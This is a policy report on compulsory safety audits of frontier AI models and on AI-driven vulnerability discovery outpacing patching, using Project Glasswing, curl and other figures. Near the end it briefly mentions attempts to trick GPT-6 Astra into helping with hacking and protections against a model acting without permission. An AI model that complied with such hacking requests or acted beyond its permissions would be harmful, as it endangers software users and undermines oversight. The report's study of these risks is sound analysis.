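According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staffer, developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If this period lasts four months, a developer that alone delays its release by a month for an audit loses a quarter of that time. If its competitors must do the same, it doesn't fall behind them. Anthropic made a similar argument for compulsory disclosure when it endorsed California's SB 53. Without the law, it said, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs", as quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*.

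Anthropic, a developer known for caution, had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but nobody could hold it to that pledge. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

However, an audit law like the one in Illinois would not have kept the pledge in force. Once Anthropic had rewritten its policy, the auditor would have checked the company against the new version. To preserve such a pledge, a law needs a standard that the company cannot rewrite. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act could provide one, depending on what the Commerce Department put in them.

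Companies sometimes hold back without being required to. Hatheway notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of the risk to software security. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that his company had slowed or stopped work on unsafe systems before and would do so again (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Hatheway objects that voluntary restraint leaves the public "relying on the discretion of a small number of executives".

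A statute is harder to abandon than a company policy, because legislators have to vote in public to weaken it. They can still change their minds, though. Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based on notices to the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

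### Delay and cost

Critics of compulsory audits worry more about lost time than about auditors' fees. Hyperdimensional argues that every week of delay cuts into the short period in which a developer can recover its costs, and that investors are financing data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world. Delay may also harm safety. Anthropic released Fable with very strict safeguards, and Hyperdimensional argues that only large-scale use would have shown the company which of them it could safely relax.

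Audit fees are small for the companies that these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit costs $300,000–600,000 at AAL-1 and about $1 million or more at AAL-2, depending on how long the auditor works and how much access it gets. Nobody has yet carried out enough such audits to check these estimates. The table applies them to a developer whose revenue is exactly at each legal threshold.

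| Threshold | Yearly revenue | AAL-1 fee as a share of revenue | AAL-2 fee ($1 million) as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | $50 million | 0.6–1.2% | 2% |
| Illinois | $500 million | 0.06–0.12% | 0.2% |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | $5 billion | 0.006–0.012% | 0.02% |

Even the 2% figure overstates the burden, because a "large" developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. A $1 million audit would add 0.3% to that. The table does not include the time the developer's own staff would spend collecting documents and answering questions.

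The sums are much smaller for high-risk uses. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000–7,500 on verification. The estimate predates the technical standards, and these costs could be far higher for an unusual or complex system.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and does not measure the effects of audits.

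Delaying a release for an audit could cost a developer far more than the audit fees. If a new model were expected to bring in $1 billion a year, each month of delay would postpone about $83 million in revenue, and the developer would permanently lose some of that if a competitor caught up in the meantime.

Supporters of compulsory checks reply that legislators can set a deadline for them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill in November 2026 that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before deployment, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, contains a similar rule for tests by the Center for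 AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body.

A deadline for government review protects developers from delay, but an understaffed agency may let models through unexamined when time runs out. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), published by the think tank Third Way, considers the $15 million budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation too small for systematic assessments. A better way to limit delay is for auditors to work alongside the developer's own testers, so that most of the audit is complete before the model is ready to ship.

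### Advantage to large companies

A large company can absorb fixed costs that would hurt a small one, and it can afford to help write the rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) has warned of "regulatory moats" that keep competitors out (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). When OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, it said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026), but stricter rules may also benefit a company that already meets them.

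amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter, concedes that the FRONTIER Act spares small laboratories and sees the danger in a shortage of assessors. If only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, the newsletter argues, the shortage works like a ban. The largest developers could book those firms years ahead, while a newcomer's money ran out in the queue.

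The sponsors respond by exempting small developers. Lehane likewise wants the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act also requires yearly official reviews of the market for assessors, including barriers to entry. These measures mostly answer the objection about fees, but reviewing the market won't by itself fix a shortage of auditors.

The record of the American states gives some support to the worry about who writes the rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with company practice up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed while more modest bills that mirror industry practice became law. Industry influence may explain this, or legislators may just prefer duties they know companies can meet. In either case, a law that codifies what the leading companies already do requires them to change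 very little.

### Standards before the science is ready

The objection that audit standards would be premature is about whether a failed audit should be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology says the audits and risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposal "rely on methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, developers might spend years preparing for them while the most serious risks changed. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, says lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. He suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

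Supporters would write the goal into law and leave the methods open. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods. But under this design, two verifiers may reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer will prefer the more lenient verifier.

Legislators can also require companies to undergo an audit without requiring them to pass it. Auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises without settled science, but blocking a release because a model is too dangerous would require much better measurements.

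### False confidence

A clean report may reassure people more than it should. Few readers of a headline about full compliance in Illinois would ask how strict the developer's own framework was. Miranda Bogen of CDT told The Deep View that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She lists measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, compulsory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she fears, evaluations may become a "checkbox exercise".

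Supporters can reply that without an audit the public has only the developer's assurances, which may mislead just as much. They can add that an auditor who states the scope and uncertainty of the work at least tells careful readers what to discount. These replies are convincing as long as the report has no legal effect. Once a law rewards a pass, for example by letting the developer cite it in court, a weak audit does harm that would not have occurred without an audit.

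### Rivals abroad

Hatheway quotes American policy's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". If American developers must wait 60 days before each release and Chinese developers don't, American users and soldiers may have to work with older models than their adversaries. The wait would add little safety if an attacker could meanwhile download an equally capable foreign model.

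However, the delay would not grow from one release to the next, because developers can keep training the next model while an auditor examines the current one. A 60-day review would put each release about 60 days behind where it would have been. That could erase a two-month American lead, but it would leave most of a one-year lead intact. China also tests generative AI services before they open to the public, though mainly for political content.

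Lehane argues that safeguards help in this competition because the United States cannot win if people don't trust the technology enough to use it. Hatheway cites an international survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. An audit would not necessarily reassure them, especially if they could not read the full results.

### Government discretion over releases

Hyperdimensional's main complaint about the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 is that even the officials who apply them do not know the requirements. It argues that officials who have no standard for granting approval will keep refusing it, leaving the best models with the government and a few large companies. Hyperdimensional considers this more dangerous than broad access because these groups are already powerful.

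This is a strong argument against secret or improvised control, but a much weaker one against audits that follow a published standard. Hyperdimensional itself takes the risks seriously and says that much of the cryptocurrency industry came to prefer clear rules to arbitrary enforcement. A private auditor who gives an opinion but has no power over the release does not limit the developer's freedom to publish.

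Limiting the consequences of a failed audit adds to the worry that audits create false confidence. Rubio-Licht argues that developers must have to fix or withhold a model that fails, since otherwise the audit is symbolic. Legislators cannot fully satisfy both those who want this and those who want restraint, and the stronger the consequences of failure, the more it matters who can appeal and on what grounds.

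### What the alternatives do

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 are cheap to comply with and give the same information to everyone, including researchers, customers and competitors, at once. Some of these readers may spot what a single auditor overlooks. But they cannot check most of what a company discloses, and Brundage and colleagues argue that many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential or take an expert to interpret.

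Liability compensates victims, which no audit can do, and it covers dangers that nobody thought to test for. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the threat of one deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Plaintiffs also need evidence, and an earlier audit report could help provide it.

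An insurer prices the risk with its own money at stake, so it has a reason to be stricter than an auditor paid by the developer. Insurance works well for common losses such as stolen data. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an insurer has no claims history to base a premium on and will probably cap what it pays out. Insurers might also refuse to cover developers that have not had an audit, which would create demand for audits without a mandate.

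Governments can use their buying power to encourage safety evaluations without regulating private sales. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies ban frontier systems from government computers unless they have gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and refuse to buy products that rely on unevaluated systems for sensitive work. A developer that wanted government contracts would have to comply, but one that sold only to consumers could ignore the rule.

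Voluntary audits can start at once and sometimes go deeper than the law requires. Anthropic says it is giving a team from METR "employee-like access", whereas the Illinois act does not mention access to the model. The Federation of American Scientists notes that companies and officials can draft and adopt voluntary rules quickly, but that companies face no legal penalty for departing from the federal framework for reviewing new models. The lack of a penalty matters because companies can abandon voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge. Of the five alternatives, voluntary audits come closest to doing what compulsory audits would do, but they are also the easiest to stop.

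### Who supports what

OpenAI supports a federal mandate with conditions. In September 2026 it endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, but not the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal law requiring outsiders to assess developers' work. OpenAI's own proposal combines a yearly audit with a compulsory CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released to the public. CAISI would recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments", and the developer would have to publish its response. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Lehane writes that Congress should not reject a good law because it is imperfect, and says that OpenAI now supports some state bills it had not previously endorsed.

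Anthropic went further in June, when it asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to leave state laws in place unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the company called for a move "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government should be able to block frontier models that fail an audit, and compared such models to aeroplanes, according to Coin Insider. The request is consistent with dropping the pledge four months earlier, since a company that will not stop alone may still want a law that requires all companies to stop. Anthropic says in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that it is more confident in some of its proposals than in others.

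Other industry leaders prefer arrangements run by the industry. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the one American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves, and Elon Musk wants competitors to test each other's models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. Meta's position is less clear. It refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but joined the White House Accord, which suggests that it accepts voluntary outside audits. Neither decision shows how it would respond to a compulsory federal audit.

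The White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its June executive order offers developers a voluntary government review of up to 30 days and explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House has even opposed state disclosure requirements. In February it told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans, and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

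In Congress, Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would protect against catastrophe and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Gottheimer doubts that private auditors are enough, because they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His bill would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

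Campaign groups disagree about how much an audit should cover. Brundage's institute, AVERI, endorsed the Illinois bill. But according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens argues on AVERI's website that such laws require secure and private audits with little guidance on how to achieve them. CDT notes that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risk, so they may miss harm to civil rights, which often comes from high-risk uses such as hiring software.

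Few expect Congress to act soon. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told a conference on December 1 that he was not confident Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Utah's legislators are meanwhile considering whether to make audits compulsory in the state. Fiefia said the public seemed to support compulsory audits strongly, but that his colleagues had not worked out how to require them without expanding the government.

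## How much faster are vulnerabilities found than fixed?

By Anthropic's own counts, it reports vulnerabilities in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) more than six times as fast as they are patched. Between May 22 and November 2, 2026, the company reported about 150 flaws a week to the software's maintainers, who patched about 23 a week. Its models found about 640 suspected flaws a week. Much of this backlog consists of minor flaws that no attacker will ever use. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a patch exists, and users may take weeks to install it.

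### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Coordinated disclosure has five stages: discovery, confirmation, a private report to the software's maintainers, a patch, and installation by users. If only discovery speeds up, the backlog of vulnerabilities awaiting confirmation grows.

AI has sped up discovery the most. Several companies told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). AI can also help confirm a flaw by writing a small test that triggers it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that such tests used to be a complicated part of reporting a flaw and now take a prompt or two.

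A person still has to decide whether the fault matters. An attacker may be unable to reach the faulty code, or someone may have already reported the fault. Maintainers repeat this assessment when they receive a report, and then need a patch that fixes the fault without breaking anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and open-source projects typically have no legal duty to fix faults.

By convention, whoever finds a vulnerability publishes its details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch appears within that time, about 45 days after the patch.

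### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It let about 50 partner organisations search their own software for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. After a month the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the top two severity grades, high and critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla could keep up because it employs the people who repair Firefox.

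Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 22 its model had listed 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. If the unreviewed ones are similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

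Press reports said at the time that maintainers had patched about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had privately reported to them. A message on Openwall (2026), a software security site, quotes the company's figures for that day as 97 patched out of 1,596 reported. Anthropic explained that most of the 90 days had yet to pass, that its count probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

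By November, the first explanation could no longer account for the number of May reports still unpatched. Anthropic's public dashboard listed 5,087 flaws reported in 680 projects as of November 2, of which 629 (12.4%) had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports were recent, but even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

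| | May 22 | November 2 | Average weekly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 126 |

The averages don't show how much discovery sped up during the autumn. Around the end of August, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's figures for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and found 26,153 suspected flaws and 421 patches. In the next ten weeks or so, the models found about 11,800 more suspected flaws, almost four times as many as in the previous three months, while patches continued at a little over 20 a week.

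Most suspected flaws have not been reported to maintainers, so the share that has been patched, 1.7%, is an unfair measure of maintainers' work. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the whole process. To get around it, the company has sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. Maintainers then have to do the sorting that paid reviewers would otherwise do.

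The confirmation rate somewhat overstates the models' accuracy. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Of the 7,349 entries in early November, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, according to a later analysis by Garrity reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

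Garrity found only 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, about a third of the 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic reveals a finding's details in the ledger only after its disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the difference. But the ledger's count of fixes rose by 15 between Garrity's two analyses, while the dashboard's rose by 208, so the ledger may be out of date. By the dashboard's count, maintainers have patched slightly less than one in eight reported flaws.

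### How a backlog grows

A simple formula gives the number of open flaws after a given time:

backlog = starting backlog + (found per week − fixed per week) × weeks

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a week in some software and its maintainers fix 200. The backlog would grow by 800 a week, or 9,600 over 12 weeks. If the maintainers doubled their repair rate to 400 a week, it would still grow by 7,200 over the same period. If discovery stopped after week 12, clearing the 9,600 flaws at 200 fixes a week would take another 48 weeks.

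The Glasswing figures fit the same pattern on a smaller scale. Anthropic had 1,499 unpatched reports in May, and the number grew by about 126 a week for a little over 23 weeks, which gives roughly 4,460 in November. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to patch these, even if Anthropic sent no more. They will reject many of the reports, so the real queue is shorter.

The formula treats all flaws as equal and both rates as constant. It also counts only known flaws, although the software contains undiscovered ones too. A growing backlog could even be good news if defenders alone knew what was in it, because they could fix the worst flaws first and leave the software safer than before. The danger depends on how likely attackers are to find the same flaws before users have the patch.

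There are signs that different people find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen a second researcher independently find a bug that AI tools had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In the Glasswing ledger, Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These examples don't show how often an attacker would find a given flaw, but they make it risky to assume that an unpatched flaw will stay secret.

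### Other evidence on discovery

Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls, reported more vulnerabilities than Glasswing's confirmed total. Its research team, Unit 42, used several companies' AI models to scan 3,915 open-source projects and counted 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities in two months, or more than 1,600 a week. Of these, 99.4% were previously unreported, and Network World reports that about 40% were high or critical in severity.

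These figures come from a vendor, Palo Alto, which announced them alongside a product that blocks attacks on flaws customers haven't patched. "Confirmed" also means less here than in Anthropic's count. AI agents tested each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and other agents checked that an attacker could use it. This is much stronger evidence than a model's unsupported opinion, but it does not show that maintainers would agree.

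In one side experiment, Palo Alto ran several models on the same code. One model found 235 vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found, and another found 139, including 93 that no other model found. A developer who has fixed everything one model found may therefore still have many flaws that a different model would find.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking skill by the length of the tasks it can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from the appearance in late 2024 of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's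 GPT-5.5 have since performed significantly better than even the faster trend predicted.

AISI says its set of tasks is narrow and its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. A model that completes longer exercises may not find more flaws in real software, and there is no equivalent measure for repair. Still, the measure comes from a government body with no security product to sell, and it shows a trend in the same direction as the vendors' counts.

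AISI has also measured how quickly these skills spread to open-weight models. The most capable one it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May 22 still lacked a known patch after more than five months, so a lag of this length leaves little time to fix flaws before open-weight models catch up.

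Hackaday, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, had assigned roughly 95,000 identifiers in 2026 by mid-November, or about 2,100 a week. Many of these flaws already have patches, so the total is not a backlog. It also partly reflects how willing people are to report what they find.

Repair can speed up as well. Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 vulnerabilities a month in 2025. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 in one batch, and by mid-November its total for the year had passed 5,100. Hackaday reported in October that Microsoft attributes the volume to bug hunting with AI. A rich company that controls the code and pays the engineers can therefore raise its output of fixes at least tenfold, though these figures don't include flaws that Microsoft knows about and has yet to fix.

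### Exploitation and installation

Releasing a patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program may reveal the flaw. This used to take a skilled person some time. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's security researchers have found at least one criminal or state operation in which AI turns a new patch into a working attack with no human involved. One operation doesn't show how common this is, but users who wait to install patches now run a greater risk.

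The time between a flaw's discovery and its patch is also becoming more dangerous. Coordinated disclosure relies on keeping the flaw secret during this period. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about. His AI agents found a way to exploit it before the public patch was available. He was only testing the danger, but an attacker who heard the same rumour could presumably have found the exploit too.

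Leaks make this worse. In October, details of a serious flaw in PHP, a language many websites are written in, came out before the agreed date, and its developers had to rush out the fix. The same thing happened with Java in November. Hackaday reports that the research firm that had found the flaw disclosed it early, and that Java's developers released patches that afternoon. But users then had to replace Java everywhere they ran it, including inside packaged copies of other software, and the usual scanning tools would not list those copies as affected.

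Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a fix exists. Help Net Security reports that a group Google suspects of spying for China used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before there was a patch, so installing it promptly could not have protected the first victims. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Mandiant, Google's security firm, puts the average "time to exploit" at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. This figure is second-hand and deserves little weight, and the average would cover only flaws that attackers used.

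Figures on how long installation takes are even weaker. According to Network World's article on Palo Alto's product, companies historically had about 55 days to test and install an update before widespread attacks began. That figure estimates how long they could safely wait, not how long they took. The American government now allows much less time for flaws already under attack. When attackers began using a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH in November, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gave other agencies three days to install the fix.

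Few private organisations have to meet such deadlines, and some have good reasons to wait. A faulty update can stop a business from working, and some updates are malicious. In November somebody slipped password-stealing code into two releases of a Microsoft programming package. Some equipment may never receive a patch. SonicWall, which makes firewalls, told customers to replace one older generation of its devices immediately. AI can help organisations decide which updates are urgent, but it can't ensure that they replace old equipment.

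### How much of the backlog matters

Attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers find. Krebs noted that only about 200 (0.2%) of the year's 95,000 numbered vulnerabilities had entered CISA's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. In October, the count for Microsoft was 26, while the company had already fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year. A defender who cannot install every patch can therefore start with the flaws on CISA's list and leave many others for later.

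If the 0.2% held for the 9,600 extra flaws in the invented example, attackers would use about 20 of them. Nobody knows in advance which 20, and one flaw in widely used software can affect thousands of organisations. The true share is also higher than the official one, since CISA lists only the attacks that somebody has noticed. Attackers have ignored most flaws partly because turning each one into an exploit took skilled labour. AI reduces the labour needed, so the share may rise.

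The models also overrate the severity of their findings. Garrity found that, of the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

Stenberg's experience with curl shows the burden this puts on the people who receive the reports. In November an Anthropic scanning service, which curl's maintainers had asked to join, sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one message. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report proposed a change that would have created the weakness it described.

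So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but only five identified a vulnerability. If other projects judged as strictly, the number of unpatched vulnerabilities from Glasswing would be far smaller than 4,458. But curl may not be typical, because experts have searched its code for years and the project recently adopted a stricter standard for what it calls a vulnerability. The same scanning service had found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, though Stenberg thinks a successful attack using it would be very unlikely.

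Critics of AI bug hunting used to complain mainly about invented reports. Stenberg says these have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026, but that his team now has the harder problem of handling a flood of mostly accurate reports about trivial matters. A maintainer can dismiss an invented flaw after failing to reproduce it, but has to study an accurate report before deciding that it doesn't matter. Since late October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws and says the project saw no way to avoid this.

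### Patches written by AI

If AI could repair flaws as fast as it finds them, the gap would close by itself. The most encouraging figure comes from Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it in its first three weeks, or about 700 a week, which is roughly 30 times the patch rate for Glasswing's open-source reports. Anthropic says this is because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The comparison suggests that much of the gap comes from who owns the code and who has time to work on it.

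However, 2,100 is a count of successes without the number of attempts. Judging AI-written patches properly requires knowing what share of them removed the flaw, broke nothing else and left no similar flaw nearby. Neither Anthropic nor the open-source projects that have described their experience report that share.

The patches proposed alongside vulnerability reports vary in usefulness. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source programs, scanned its projects with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, it reports few false alarms and says each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. At curl, some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. When Stenberg wrote about the 45 reports, his team had yet to deal with 11 of the bugs.

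A hasty patch can create new work. Whenever curl announces fixes, Stenberg says, researchers with AI tools immediately look for anything the fixes missed and for similar mistakes elsewhere. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has nevertheless begun to let paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers finish reviewing and testing them. These customers get patches sooner but have to do some of the testing themselves.

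Volunteer projects are mainly short of people who know the code well enough to approve a change. In March 2026, a group of technology companies that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI put up $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort incoming reports and fix the vulnerabilities, according to the Atlantic Council. This was a month before Glasswing began, and before Anthropic sent most of the 5,087 reports that maintainers have now received.

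## Would an audit before release give defenders time?

An audit before release could give defenders some time to repair their software, but probably not enough at the present rate of repair. If the audit shows that a new model can find serious software flaws, the developer or a regulator has grounds to delay the release, strengthen the safeguards or let defenders use the model first. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders make repairs and how soon attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

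### From the repair gap to an audit

The repair gap is used to argue for compulsory audits as follows. Models find flaws faster than people fix them, so releasing a stronger model to everyone adds to the flaws that attackers can use. An audit would reveal the model's ability before release, somebody would then hold the model back, and defenders would patch the flaws in the meantime.

However, the audit's findings may have no consequences. Under Illinois's yearly audit, for example, the developer can release the model whatever the auditor reports. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

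Even a long delay before release does little to help defenders who don't know where the flaws are. If an auditor reports only that a model is very good at breaking into web servers, the people who maintain web servers don't learn what to fix. They need either access to the model or a list of the flaws it found. Audits do uncover a few specific flaws as a by-product, but these go into the same queue as everyone else's reports.

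### How Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans for a general release and still needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. The first users included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

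In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of them work in power, water or health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

According to Anthropic, AISI reported that the model was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. Outside security firms checked many of the flaws the model found, and Anthropic consulted the American government. But Anthropic chose the partners, and no outside body had to approve its choices or how long it held the model back.

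The original arrangement lasted 26 weeks. In June the American government suspended Fable 5 through an export-control directive that also covered Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. An order meant to stop attackers from using a model can therefore also prevent defenders from using it.

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme, which had given vetted security teams looser filters on its less capable models. The combined programme, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) explains who can join each one:

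- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming vulnerabilities. Companies, public bodies, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply, and Anthropic aims to reply within a few days.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user is authorised to test. A review can take a few weeks, and individual researchers cannot apply.
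- Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic vets them together with the American government, and existing Glasswing members move here automatically.

By October, Glasswing's partners had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches at just over 9,300, or about 7% of the flaws that the partners and Anthropic had found together. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and a single patch may fix several flaws. Still, the figures suggest that most of the known flaws remained unfixed even after a head start of several months.

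### How OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made its decision about GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework, a policy with risk thresholds the company sets itself. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

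Less than four weeks passed between the warning and the release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, but the delay gave most defenders no time with the model. OpenAI says it used the time to strengthen protections against misuse and against the model acting without permission. For example, in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

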